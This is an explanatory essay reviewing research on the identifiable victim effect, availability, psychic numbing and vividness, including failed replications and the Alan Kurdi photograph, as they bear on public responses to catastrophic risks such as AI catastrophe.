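# Identifiable victims, availability and psychic numbing in responses to catastrophic risk

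## Identified lives, statistical lives and how the experiments work

Three psychological findings often come up in writing about why people neglect very large dangers. The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to give more help to a particular person in danger than to people known only as a number or a probability. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Psychic numbing is the loss of feeling in response to mass death. Together, they suggest that most people will be unmoved by a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, with victims nobody can name and a toll in the millions or billions. Some writers on AI risk draw that conclusion about disasters that AI might cause. Whether they are right depends partly on how solid the experiments are.

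### Schelling's distinction

The economist Thomas Schelling contrasted identified and statistical lives in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". He imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas. He thought strangers would swamp the post office with small change to save her. He then imagined a report that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise very slightly. He expected few people to shed a tear or reach for a chequebook. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with this passage, and many later experiments also start from it.

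The girl is an identified victim, a particular person whom others already know to be in danger. The people who would die in the worse hospitals are statistical victims. They will also be real people, but nobody can identify them on the day of the vote.

Schelling mainly wanted to find a way to value public safety, a problem that Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces to the RAND Corporation. In 1949 the US Air Force asked RAND, a research institute, to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts gave the lives of aircrews zero weight. Under their model, the best strategy was to fill the sky with cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. This plan infuriated the Air Force's commanders, many of whom were former pilots. RAND's economists spent much of the next decade on how to weigh crews' lives against dollars.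 Schelling, who had worked at RAND, set aside the question of what a known person's life is worth, which he considered a moral matter beyond economics, and asked what people would pay to reduce their own small risk of dying.

In an example from Banzhaf, cleaner air in a city of one million people cuts each resident's risk of premature death by only 1 in 500,000, but should save two lives across the city. Suppose each resident would pay 20 dollars for that reduction (the price is invented). Dividing 20 dollars by 1/500,000 gives 10 million dollars, which economists call the value of a statistical life. The figure reflects what residents would pay to slightly reduce their own risk, not what they think any particular neighbour's life is worth. Governments use such figures to decide which safety measures are worth their cost.

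Schelling did not think the method would carry over to the girl. He wrote that the death of a particular person brings on "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", and that most of this disappears when the death is statistical (quoted in Small and Loewenstein, 2003, *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*).

As Jenni and Loewenstein point out, his example combines several differences. The girl is vivid: readers learn her age, her hair and the date she hopes to reach. She will certainly die without the operation, whereas the hospital deaths are only probable. She is also the entire group at risk, so saving her saves everyone in it. In Jenni and Loewenstein's illustration, 120 people who will probably die in plane crashes this year are 120 out of the millions who fly, but once a plane has crashed, they are 120 out of the 120 on board. Finally, people decide about the girl after she has fallen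 ill, when refusing invites blame, while voters decide about the hospitals beforehand. Any of these differences could explain the many small donations, even if identification itself had no effect.

Philosophers disagree about whether the preference for identified lives is a mistake. Douglas MacLean argued that lavish rescues make no economic sense next to what the same effort could do for statistical risks, while Allan Gibbard held that it is immoral to stand by when one can save an identifiable life. Jenni and Loewenstein think the answer depends on what causes the effect. If the cause is vividness, a policy that follows the preference lets media coverage determine who gets aid, which is hard to defend. If the cause is the concentration of risk, fairness offers some defence, since many people think nobody should bear far more than their share of danger. But how concentrated a risk seems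 often depends on how the group at risk is described. A disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population can also be described as killing a tenth of the whole population.

Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, describe the practical consequence of favoring identified lives as reactive spending that puts treatment ahead of prevention. That would be a bad approach to a danger that might leave nobody to treat.

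### Availability, numbing and catastrophic risk

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the work on availability as part of their research on heuristics, the mental shortcuts that people use in place of calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, discusses their 1973 work on availability in a survey of biases that may distort judgments of global risks. People using this shortcut judge how common something is by how easily they recall examples. Ease of recall is often a fair guide, since common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example easy or hard to recall.

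The idea of psychic numbing came from interviews rather than experiments. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton talked with survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and wrote *Death in Life* about what he heard (Michigan Public, 2023). He used "psychic numbing" to mean a diminished capacity to feel. The psychologist Paul Slovic later applied the term to people who merely read about mass death. In *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act*, a paper on genocide, Slovic (2007) argues that death tolls are dry statistics that spark no emotion and so do not move people to act. This stretches Lifton's idea considerably, because losing the ability to feel while surrounded by the dead is very different from reading about deaths in a newspaper and feeling nothing to begin with.

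Writers on catastrophic risk cite the three lines of research together because all three seem to apply to rare disasters. Before such a disaster, there are no identified victims and few or no examples to recall, and the number of possible deaths is too large to grasp emotionally. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener attributes the neglect of these risks to an "unavailability heuristic", mass numbing and weak deterrence, the last of which has more to do with law and incentives. In what follows, an AI catastrophe means mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction caused by AI systems or their misuse. Restraint means limits that governments or developers accept on building or using a dangerous technology.

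### Feeling as a guide to risk

Much of this work draws on a theory about affect, the quick sense of good or bad that accompanies a thought, whether or not the person notices it. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of how quickly a feeling comes with the word "treasure" or the word "hate". Slovic and colleagues propose that memories and images are tagged with such feelings, and that people draw on all these tags when making a judgment. On this account, someone asked how dangerous nuclear power is answers an easier question, such as "how do I feel about nuclear power?" The availability heuristic relies on how easily examples come to mind. The two shortcuts can also work in sequence, if recalling an accident produces dread and the dread then raises the estimate of the risk.

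The best-known evidence concerns risks and benefits. People see riskier technologies as less beneficial, although across real technologies risk and benefit should rise together, if they are related at all, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. If one overall feeling produces both judgments, then information about only one of them should shift the other. Someone who reads that nuclear power is dangerous should come to think it less useful, even if the text doesn't mention its uses. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 with texts that presented a technology's risk, or its benefit, as high or low, and they reported the predicted pattern.

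Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the same pattern, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. They also caution that neither experiment showed that feeling carries the effect from one judgment to the other, a point that popular versions of the theory tend to omit. People might instead infer one from the other without relying on feeling. The link between judged risk and judged benefit is therefore well supported, while the explanation by affect is plausible but less certain.

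Slovic and colleagues also argue that people use a number in their judgments only if they can tell whether it is good or bad. Percentages run from 0 to 100, so 98% sounds excellent. A count of lives has no such scale, so saving 150 lives, on its own, seems only vaguely good. They call the resulting stronger influence of percentages "proportion dominance". It is one reason to expect people to feel little about large death tolls.

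The affect heuristic also implies that probability hardly matters when an outcome carries strong feeling, a point that gets less attention in discussions of numbing. The thought of winning a lottery, for example, is about as pleasant at odds of one in ten million as at one in ten thousand. This would explain why public worry about nuclear power persists even when people learn how small the probabilities are. The theory therefore implies that people will ignore improbable, abstract or future dangers only when those dangers call up no strong image. Whether AI catastrophe calls up such an image is an empirical question.

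### How to read the experiments

In most of the experiments, researchers write two or more versions of an appeal, randomly assign people to read one of them, and compare the responses. Small and Loewenstein, for instance, used two versions of a charity letter that differed only in whether the charity had already chosen the family it would help. Random assignment spreads generous people, rich people and people in a bad mood across both groups, so any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the letter. It does not show which feature of the letter caused the difference. A photograph, for example, identifies a child, but it also shows that the child is young, or pretty, or ill.

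The experiments measure responses in several ways. Jenni and Loewenstein had participants rate, from one to five, how much attention a risk deserves. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, first asked students how much they would give towards a child's treatment, and in a later study collected real contributions. Hypothetical gifts cost nothing, so they may reflect sympathy or a wish to look decent more than willingness to pay. Real donations are better evidence, although the sums are small and often come from a fee the experimenter paid participants minutes earlier. A higher average donation can mean that more people gave or that donors gave more each. None of these measures is a vote, a law or a treaty, so any inference from them to restraint needs a separate argument.

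A statistically significant difference is not necessarily a large one. Significance, usually p < .05, means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than one time in twenty if the two versions had the same effect. With enough participants, even a trivial difference passes that test. An effect size measures how large the difference is, regardless of the number of participants. Cohen's d divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual responses. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in responses associated with the version people read. Partial eta squared is a similar share, calculated after removing the variation explained by other factors in the experiment.

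If the correlation between which appeal people read and how much they gave is r = .05, the appeal explains 0.25% of the variation in donations. With two equal groups, that corresponds to a d of about 0.10, or a gap of 20 cents if donations have a standard deviation of two dollars. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who read the stronger appeal will have given more about 53 times in 100, assuming donations follow a bell curve. A 20-cent gap may matter to a charity that mails a million letters, but the effect is close to useless for predicting how a particular person will respond.

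Small effects also need large samples. An experiment with the conventional 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.10 needs nearly 1,600 people in each group, while a d of 0.50 needs only 64. When samples are too small, publication bias can greatly exaggerate an effect, because journals prefer positive findings and researchers often leave null results unpublished. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 and many teams each run a study with 40 people per group. Only about seven in a hundred of those studies will reach significance, and a study of that size must show a d of roughly 0.45 to do so. If journals print only the significant studies, the published effect will be more than four times the true one, even if no one cheated. A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, will have the same error unless the analysts find the missing studies or correct for their absence.

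Preregistration is the main defence against selective reporting. Before collecting data, researchers lodge a public, dated plan with their hypothesis, sample size, analysis and rules for excluding participants. This makes it harder to try ten analyses and report only the one that worked, because readers can compare the paper with the plan. Efendic and colleagues used preregistration, with two teams working independently. They calculated that 588 people would give a 95% chance of detecting the weakest significant effect in the original experiment, and then aimed for 750 to 800. They also disclosed that they had dropped an extra condition from the British study because of a methodological problem, a change that preregistration makes visible but doesn't prevent.

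Their study was a direct replication, meaning that it followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible. A conceptual replication tests the same idea by other means, as Small and Loewenstein did when they followed a laboratory game with the charity letter. Conceptual replications show whether an idea holds beyond one set of materials, but they are weak at exposing a false finding because researchers can always blame a failure on the new materials. A failed direct replication is harder to explain away. It may still reflect a different country or decade, or a famous appeal that participants have seen before, but if the study is large and preregistered, its failure can reasonably count for more than a dozen small successes that were not preregistered.

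## The identifiable victim effect and its failed replications

For about fifteen years, the identifiable victim effect looked like one of the more reliable findings in research on giving. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, credit it with helping to make individual stories popular in charity appeals. Several much larger experiments have since looked for the effect, and most did not find it. How much this undermines the effect depends on what "identified" means, because the early studies often changed several things at once.

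The standard example is Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well in 1987. Strangers sent her family more than $700,000. Like Schelling's girl, she was already determined, meaning it was settled who the victim was. She was also vividly described and made up the whole group at risk. Finally, she was a single victim, which later experiments treated as a separate feature. An experiment that compares a named child with a famine varies all four features. Researchers have studied all of them under the name of identification, although strictly only determination separates an identified victim from a statistical one.

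### The early experiments

Jenni and Loewenstein made the first systematic attempt to separate these features. They wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in one respect and asked 127 students and shoppers how important it was to act. Of the participants, 86 rated each scenario separately and 41 compared the two side by side.

Vividness did not raise the scores. When a helicopter had to rescue either "a person" from a car crash or a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents, only 8 raters gave the secretary the higher score, while 13 favored the anonymous person and 64 scored them equally. Certainty mattered a little. Raters cared more about ten pots of yogurt that would definitely kill ten people than about an allergy that would probably kill about ten, but the preference mostly disappeared when people saw the two cases together. Raters were predicted to care more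 about acting after the harm had begun, but by 24 to 12 they thought it more important to find a camper before a pesticide reached her than to find someone who had already been exposed.

The share of the at-risk group that would be saved clearly affected raters' preferences. One programme would save all 25 people who die each year at a particular highway interchange, and the other would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. Raters favored the interchange programme by 44 to 13. People who saw the two side by side, and so could see that both saved the same number of lives, still favored it by 21 to 3, so they seem to have endorsed the preference on reflection.

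A second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, gave similar results. In one scenario, a man is trapped in a collapsed parking garage, and engineers want to close a highway that carries 230,000 cars a day because vibration from the traffic might kill him. Some participants read only about "a man", while others read about, for example, Bob Wright, a 42-year-old teacher and basketball coach with a wife and a three-year-old son. Support for closing the road was about the same either way. Participants said they cared slightly less when the article included a photograph, but the difference was well within chance. They gave higher priority to a footbridge that would prevent two deaths a year when those were 2 of 4 deaths than when they were 2 of 1,700, although this difference narrowly missed significance (p < .06). Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that "percentage of reference group saved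 effect" might be a better name for the whole phenomenon.

That conclusion rests on small samples and on ratings rather than money. Jenni and Loewenstein admitted that a scheme that saves 25 people out of 25 also sounds more effective than one that saves 25 out of 50,000, so people may have been judging the scheme rather than the victims. Kogut and Ritov objected to the null result on vividness because every participant had read about several victims in a row, which may have weakened the response to any one of them.

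Small and Loewenstein doubted that the share of the group fully explained the effect, so they tested determination on its own. Students received $10 in tokens, and then half of them drew cards telling them that they had lost it. Each student who kept the money drew the number of one loser and could share some of the $10 with that person. Nobody learned anyone else's identity. The only difference was that some students drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew it before deciding gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12 (d of about 0.6), a large difference for such a small change in procedure. In both groups fewer than one in five gave nothing, so drawing the number first mainly changed how much people gave.

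In the follow-up, 234 people around Pittsburgh read the charity letter mentioned earlier, an appeal from Habitat for Humanity. They gave an average of $2.93 of the $5 they had just earned when the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 when it had not. The effect here is less than half as large (d of about 0.26) and only just significant (p = .05).

Kogut and Ritov returned to the effect of describing victims, this time keeping constant the share of the group that could be saved. Their students read about sick children in a medical center who would die unless someone raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. The story was about either one child or eight. The sum was the same in both versions, and the drug would save all the children in the story or none. With no details, students offered an average of 47 shekels for one child and 44 for eight. When the story included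 an age, a name and a photograph, the average rose to 84 shekels for one child but was 43 for the group. A name and age without the photograph made no significant difference.

Their second study, with 112 students, found the same pattern and also measured feelings. Average distress was 5.3 out of 7 for a single identified child, 4.0 for a single unidentified child and 4.4 for a group, whether identified or not. Sympathy ratings hardly varied. In the third study, 78 students who had just earned ten shekels gave an average of 6.37 to one identified child and 3.22 to a group of eight. The money was real, but every child was identified, so the result is evidence for the singularity effect, the reported tendency to give more to one victim than to a group, rather than for the effect of identification. Kogut and Ritov also warned that the results might not hold for other victims, because theirs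 were attractive young children from the students' own society.

### What happened when people learned about the bias

In the most famous experiment in this literature, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006, *Sympathy and callousness*) paid 121 people sitting alone in a university student center in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills each to complete a survey about technology. Participants also received an envelope and one of two appeals from the charity Save the Children. One had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and said that any gift would go to her. The other gave statistics, including that food shortages affected more than three million children in Malawi and that four million Angolans had been forced from their homes.

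Half of each group first read a short lesson. It explained that people usually react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, and it used Jessica McClure as the example. The average gifts were:

| | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people consistent, but only by halving their gifts to Rokia. Gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed.

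Three further studies tested possible explanations. The first examined whether participants had taken "people give more to identifiable victims" as a hint that they give too much. It presented the lesson to 99 new people, either in that form or as "people give less to statistical victims". The wording made no significant difference, and average gifts stayed between $1.00 and $1.43. In the next study, 159 people saw Rokia, the statistics or both. The average gift was $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the statistics and $1.43 for the two together, so people gave less to Rokia when they also saw the scale of the famine. In the last study, 165 people either solved arithmetic problems or wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby" before reading the appeal. Rokia received an average of $2.34 after the feelings task and $1.19 after the arithmetic. The task made no significant difference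 to gifts for the statistics.

Small and colleagues explained these results with two modes of thought. On their account, a single child automatically evokes sympathy, which careful thought can suppress, whereas a statistic evokes little feeling, and careful thought adds none. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct the neglect of large dangers by explaining the bias to people.

Small and colleagues' own data fit the account only in part. Readers of the two appeals did not differ significantly in how upset, sympathetic or touched they said they were. But feelings were more strongly correlated with giving among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (r = .55) than in the other three groups (.33 to .39). Small and colleagues also doubted that deliberation always makes people less generous. They cited an experiment by Skitka and others in which liberals gave less help to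 AIDS patients whom they might blame for their illness, but only when a second task kept them from thinking it over.

A more basic problem is that the Rokia and statistical appeals differed in more than whether they identified a victim. Hart and colleagues point out that the Rokia appeal had a picture, told a story, focused on a child and explained how the money would help. The other appeal was a list of facts, partly about adults, with no picture and no account of what a donation would do. Charity professionals would expect the first to raise more money whether or not identification has any effect. The samples were also small, with about 30 people in each group, so a difference could reach significance only if the effect was large or chance exaggerated it.

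### Pooling the studies

In *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an overall correlation of r = .05, equivalent to the 20-cent gap in the earlier worked example. The effect was reliable mainly under conditions close to those of the Rokia letter, above all when the appeal was about a single victim and asked for money, and when it showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the need.

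Even this small average may be too high. The three studies in the set with the most statistical power had effects close to zero, and the largest, with 12,802 participants, had r = .004. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalyzed the same studies by averaging many statistical models, with and without a real effect and with and without publication bias, and weighting each by how well it accounts for the data. Their estimate was r = .002, which is less than one cent on donations with a two-dollar standard deviation. They reported moderate evidence of publication bias, and the data were about fifteen times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

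An average near zero can still hide a real effect in some settings, and these 41 results mixed determination, description and different kinds of victim. The reanalysis is therefore strong evidence against a general effect but weaker evidence against the narrow version with the photographed child. Attempts to repeat the original experiments are a better test of that version.

### Repeating the experiments

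Maier and colleagues also reran the Rokia study with a large sample, a preregistered plan and hypothetical donations. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving (partial eta squared = .000, upper confidence limit .003). The *Sympathy and callousness* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this as the only recorded attempt to replicate the 2006 paper and marks it as failed.

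Kogut and Ritov's experiment also failed to replicate. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated their second study with Americans recruited online and analyzed 1,835 responses, compared with 112 participants in the original. About half of the respondents saw one of the four original versions. Out of a hypothetical $5, they offered $2.75 for a single identified child and $2.85 for a single unidentified one, and $2.72 for an identified group of eight and $2.70 for an unidentified group. In the original, the combination of being single and being identified explained about 6% of the variation in gifts. In the replication it explained none, although the study could have detected an effect of under 1%. Distress did not differ across the four versions either.

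The other half read about identified children who were explicitly described as American or Russian. These participants offered less for the Russian children than for the American ones (d of about 0.24) and reported less distress about them.

Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023) tested determination, the purest form of the effect, with real money in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan and committed to publishing before anyone knew the results. Across two experiments with 3,671 people, each participant chose either 60 pence for themselves and 10 for a poor child, or 50 pence for each. In the first experiment, the researchers had either already picked the child or would pick one afterwards, much as in the experiment with the numbered slips. Participants chose the generous option 93% of the time for a child already picked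 and 92% of the time for a child yet to be picked. In the second experiment, some participants saw the child's name, age, nationality and photograph, but this did not increase giving either.

In the first of these results, 92% of people were already generous, so identification had almost no room to increase generosity. Vu and colleagues also ran a version in which participants could avoid finding out what the child would get. Generosity there fell to 65% for a child already picked and under 60% for a child yet to be picked. That difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it was not statistically significant (p = .061 in an exploratory analysis). The experiment doesn't prove that determination has no effect, but it does make an effect as large as the one from the numbered slips look very unlikely.

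Hart and colleagues addressed the flaws in the Rokia materials in two experiments. The first used a fictional charity for single mothers. Its 924 American participants read about one named woman, five named women, millions of women, or one woman together with the statistics. They said how much of a possible $50 prize they would give, how they felt, whether they would volunteer and which laws they would support. In the second, 1,085 people read about either one person or many, with a portrait, a map or no image, so that the picture and the text varied independently. Hart and colleagues found no significant difference between responses to one person and responses to many in either experiment.

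Five further studies help to explain at which step an identified victim fails to increase donations. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) recruited 7,996 people online, mostly to study a fundraising technique called unit asking. The charity asks donors what they would give to help one person before it asks what they would give to help the whole group. In the first study, people who answered the extra question offered an average of $90 to buy Christmas presents for 20 poor kindergarten children, compared with $47 among people who didn't.

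Identifying a victim did not significantly increase giving. The researchers first showed participants a photograph of one of the children, which made no significant difference. They then added a short story about Laura, aged four, whose parents could not afford gifts. The story raised people's distress but did not significantly change the amounts they offered. Next they asked participants to build up a detailed mental picture of a child who gets no present on Christmas Day. This widened the gap in distress, to between 4.6 and 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people given no identifying details, but giving again stayed about the same. Finally they used a letter from the parents of a girl who had died of cancer, which had produced a clear effect for other researchers. Readers of the letter were more distressed than readers of a general description of the hospital, but they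 offered less, $56 rather than $71.

The last result might be simply because a donation could no longer help the girl in the letter. In all of these studies, the money was for 20 children and the identified child was an example, so they test the effect of a poster child rather than a fund for one victim. The finding about emotion is still informative because, in theory, identifying a victim produces feeling, which leads people to give. Moche and colleagues repeatedly found that identification increased emotion but not donations. Having people rate their feelings before deciding how much to give did raise the average donation from $46 to $60 in one study, whether or not the appeal identified a child. In the next study, it worked only for people who had not also answered the unit-asking question.

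The most recent overview reaches a similar conclusion. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, summarizes a July 2026 working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam, who searched the research on giving for replications. Replications make up fewer than 1% of publications, and about 60% of them agreed with the original study. Direct requests, matched donations and unit asking held up, but the identifiable victim effect failed in field experiments and in a registered report. Bekkers and colleagues also checked published statistics automatically and found that in 13% of papers an error changed whether a result counted as significant. About 70% of those errors favored the researchers' own hypothesis.

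### The case for the original findings

Defenders of the effect have several replies, and some of them are reasonable when taken one study at a time.

Many of the failed replications used hypothetical gifts, which provide weaker evidence than real ones. But Kogut and Ritov found their effect twice with hypothetical gifts before they tried real ones, and Vu and colleagues found no effect with real payments.

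The scale may also have been too short. Kogut and Ritov let students name any amount, while Majumder and colleagues allowed only whole dollars up to five. In one of Majumder and colleagues' conditions, about 36% chose the maximum, and some of them might have offered more to a single child. The researchers accept that this may have made their study less sensitive. However, the same scale detected a small effect, the lower offers for Russian children. The Rokia experiment had also used a $5 limit, and Moche and colleagues, who let people name their own figure, did not find the identifiable victim effect either.

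Majumder and colleagues slightly distorted the original photographs, and a blurred image of a child may be less moving. That might account for the flat distress ratings in their study, but it can't account for the results of Moche and colleagues, whose materials did raise distress.

The participants were different too. The original studies took place with students in Israel or face to face in Pennsylvania, and most of the later ones took place online with Americans more than a decade afterwards. None of the replications described here recreated the scene in which a person sits alone with five real dollar bills and an envelope, and the effect may depend on that scene. Majumder and colleagues fairly point out that an effect confined to one population or one set of photographs would matter much less in theory and in practice.

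The strongest objection to the defense is that it needs a different excuse for each failure, with the ceiling for one study, the blurring for another and the dead girl for a third. Publication bias and small samples would explain all of the early successes, as well as why the effect shrinks as studies get larger, which the 12,802-person study shows most plainly. In a face-to-face appeal, a single, photographed, blameless child may still raise somewhat more money than a table of statistics. But it now looks unlikely that people generally value identified lives much more than statistical ones, as measured by what they give.

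### What remains

The replications described above did not vary the share of the group at risk, unlike the other three features. Jenni and Loewenstein's result on that share therefore still stands, though it rests on two small studies. The effect also doesn't depend on identified victims, since people will favor saving 25 out of 25 over 25 out of 50,000 without knowing their names.

The lesson about deliberation is harder to judge. If Rokia had no real advantage over the statistics, the lesson had no advantage to remove, and the $2.83 may have been due to chance. But Moche and colleagues report that in an earlier study from their group, other ways of making people deliberate also reduced gifts to a single identified victim without raising gifts to the many. This is some independent support for the claim that careful thought about numbers can make people less generous to one person, though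 neither study gives much evidence that it makes them more generous to many.

The effect does appear in language models. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) ran versions of these experiments on 16 models in almost 52,000 trials and found a pooled d of 0.22, about twice the human average for single victims. The effect was very large in some models trained to follow instructions (up to 1.56) and reversed in models specialized for reasoning (down to −0.85). Models learn from human writing, which includes many charity appeals about a single child, so these results may reflect how people write about victims more than how they respond to them.

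The failed replications undermine only the claim that unknown people in danger get less help because nobody can identify them. If identified victims get about the same as statistical ones, the lack of an identified victim can't be what keeps people from helping. The replications don't show that people respond well to mass suffering. In Majumder and colleagues' study, participants offered no more to save eight children than to save one, a clear case of scope insensitivity.

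The effect may even reverse for policy support, which is closer to restraint than charity is. Hart and colleagues review experiments by Shanto Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare programmes more after seeing statistics on poverty than after seeing the story of one poor person. In an earlier experiment by Hart, people who read a news story about climate change endangering many polar bears supported climate policies more than people who read about one bear. One explanation is that a story about one person invites readers to hold that person responsible, while statistics make the problem look like everyone's responsibility. But when Hart and colleagues asked their 924 participants about laws to help single mothers, they found no significant difference in either direction.

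## Vividness in photographs, films and stories

A charity appeal about one child is usually both vivid and about an identified person, but either can occur without the other. A film of a burning city is vivid even if it identifies no one, while a name on a casualty list identifies a victim but gives the reader almost nothing to picture. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross defined vivid information as concrete, emotionally rich and imagery-provoking, which does not require an identified victim. *Beyond the Obvious*, a paper on decision making, also uses this definition.

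Disasters that haven't happened yet have no victims to name, but films and stories can still depict them vividly. If vividness is moving on its own, the absence of victims is a smaller obstacle to making people care than it first appears.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015 Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy, drowned as his family tried to reach the Greek island of Kos from Turkey. A photograph of him lying face down on a Turkish beach appeared on front pages around the world the next day, and more than 20 million people saw it on social media. By then the Syrian war had killed about 250,000 people in more than four years, by a conservative estimate, and monitoring groups had published the rising toll throughout.

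The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees in Sweden on 4 August, so its records cover the weeks on either side of the photograph. These are the average daily donations, leaving out single gifts of more than a million kronor:

| | Kronor per day | Compared with the week before |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | about 55 times |
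| Second week after | 404,626 | nearly 12 times |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | no significant difference |

The number of gifts per day rose more than 100-fold, even more than the amount donated. The average gift must therefore have shrunk by almost half or more, which suggests that the photograph mainly brought in new donors who gave modest sums. Donations later fell even though the need did not, with between 36,000 and 40,000 refugees a month seeking asylum in Sweden throughout the period.

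Monthly giving was the part of the response that lasted. The number of people who signed up to give every month rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and almost none of them had cancelled by the following January. (The published cancellation rate is 0.02%, which would be less than one person, so it is probably an error for 2%.) Someone who sets up a monthly payment has to feel moved only once, rather than each time they give.

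These records can't show how much of the rise the photograph caused, because there was no comparison group that didn't see it. Within days of its publication, Germany also admitted thousands of refugees stranded in Hungary, which kept the crisis in the news. The records also can't separate the effect of vividness from that of identification, since the photograph showed a single, real and very young child whose name soon became known. Alan Kurdi's death does point towards vividness, because no donation could help him and people who gave were responding to him as an image of the crisis. In the experiments by Moche and colleagues, a letter about a girl who had already died upset readers but did not make them more generous.

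There is also a selection problem, because people discuss this photograph for its large effect, and many other pictures of refugee children had no comparable one. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* contrasts it with the drowning of 700 refugees on 26 May 2016, which received far less coverage and drew no compassionate response from politicians. The case shows that an image can have an enormous effect, but it is a poor guide to the effect of other images.

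Policy did change in some places. The British prime minister, David Cameron, said that the pictures had deeply moved him as a father. In Canada, according to *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability*, the emotional response made refugees a potent issue in the 2015 federal election and led to the resettlement of some 40,000 Syrians over the next two years. In a survey of Canadians who privately sponsored refugees, 83% said the boy's death had influenced them "very" or "somewhat" to get involved. The survey covered only people who had become sponsors and asked about their motives afterwards, so it probably overstates the effect. Still, Canadians could act on their feelings, because there was an election within weeks and a sponsorship programme that ordinary people could join.

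Nothing similar was available for the war itself, which continued. Boat disasters killed 2,510 people between January and May 2016. The Conversation's *How much power can one image actually have?* (2017) describes this as the usual pattern, in which pictures of suffering prompt a brief emotional reaction rather than a sustained humanitarian response.

### Stories, statistics and memory

A vivid case might influence people for longer than a death toll partly because they remember it better. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) tested this in a series of controlled experiments in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*. They gave people information either as a story, a qualitative account of one instance, or as a statistic that summarized many instances, and tracked its effect on their beliefs over a day. At first the statistics had the larger effect. A day later the average effect of a statistic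 had faded by 73%, and that of a story by only 32%.

Suppose a statistic initially moves someone's estimate by 20 percentage points and a story moves it by 10 (both numbers are invented). A day later, the statistic's effect has fallen to 5.4 points and the story's to 6.8. At these rates of decay, a statistic must start out about two and a half times as strong as a story to have the same effect a day later.

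The explanation starts from the idea that memory depends on cues. A question acts as a cue and brings back only the memories that resemble it. Other memories that resemble the cue compete with the right one and can block it, which psychologists call interference. A percentage looks like the other percentages a person has read that week, so it has many competitors, while a story about a waiter who ran down the street to return a customer's wallet has few.

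On this account, a person who "forgets" a statistic may still have it stored but fail to retrieve it. *Stories, statistics, and memory* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people recall stories more accurately than statistics, that the stories' qualitative content causes this, and that failed retrieval seems to be the main cause of the gap. The first working paper, also called *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, adds that people recall statistics better when a prompt reminds them of the context, so a well-placed reminder can partly restore their memory of a number. The retrieval account also implies that the gap doesn't depend on stories being moving, and that people should also remember a dull story if it resembles nothing else.

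A memorable case may also be misleading. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, researchers point out that unrepresentative stories could keep misperceptions alive for a long time. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) studied false stories and found that they made people imagine the events, which the researchers measured through self-reports and the emotional tone of recorded speech. People were also more confident in beliefs formed after false stories than after false numbers, although the stories took them further from what a rational reader would conclude. The effect seems to occur even among people who say the story didn't influence them.

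### Is vivid information more persuasive?

Nisbett and Ross argued in 1980 that vivid information influences people more than pallid, abstract statements. They suggested that people pay more attention to it, think about it more and recall it more easily. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research and found little support for a general effect of vividness on judgment. They found some evidence that people remember vivid material better, but it was generally no more persuasive.

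This may not conflict with the memory experiments. Graeber and colleagues found that statistics had a stronger effect at first, but that the effect of stories faded more slowly. A researcher who measures attitudes only a few minutes after people read a message would miss that advantage of stories.

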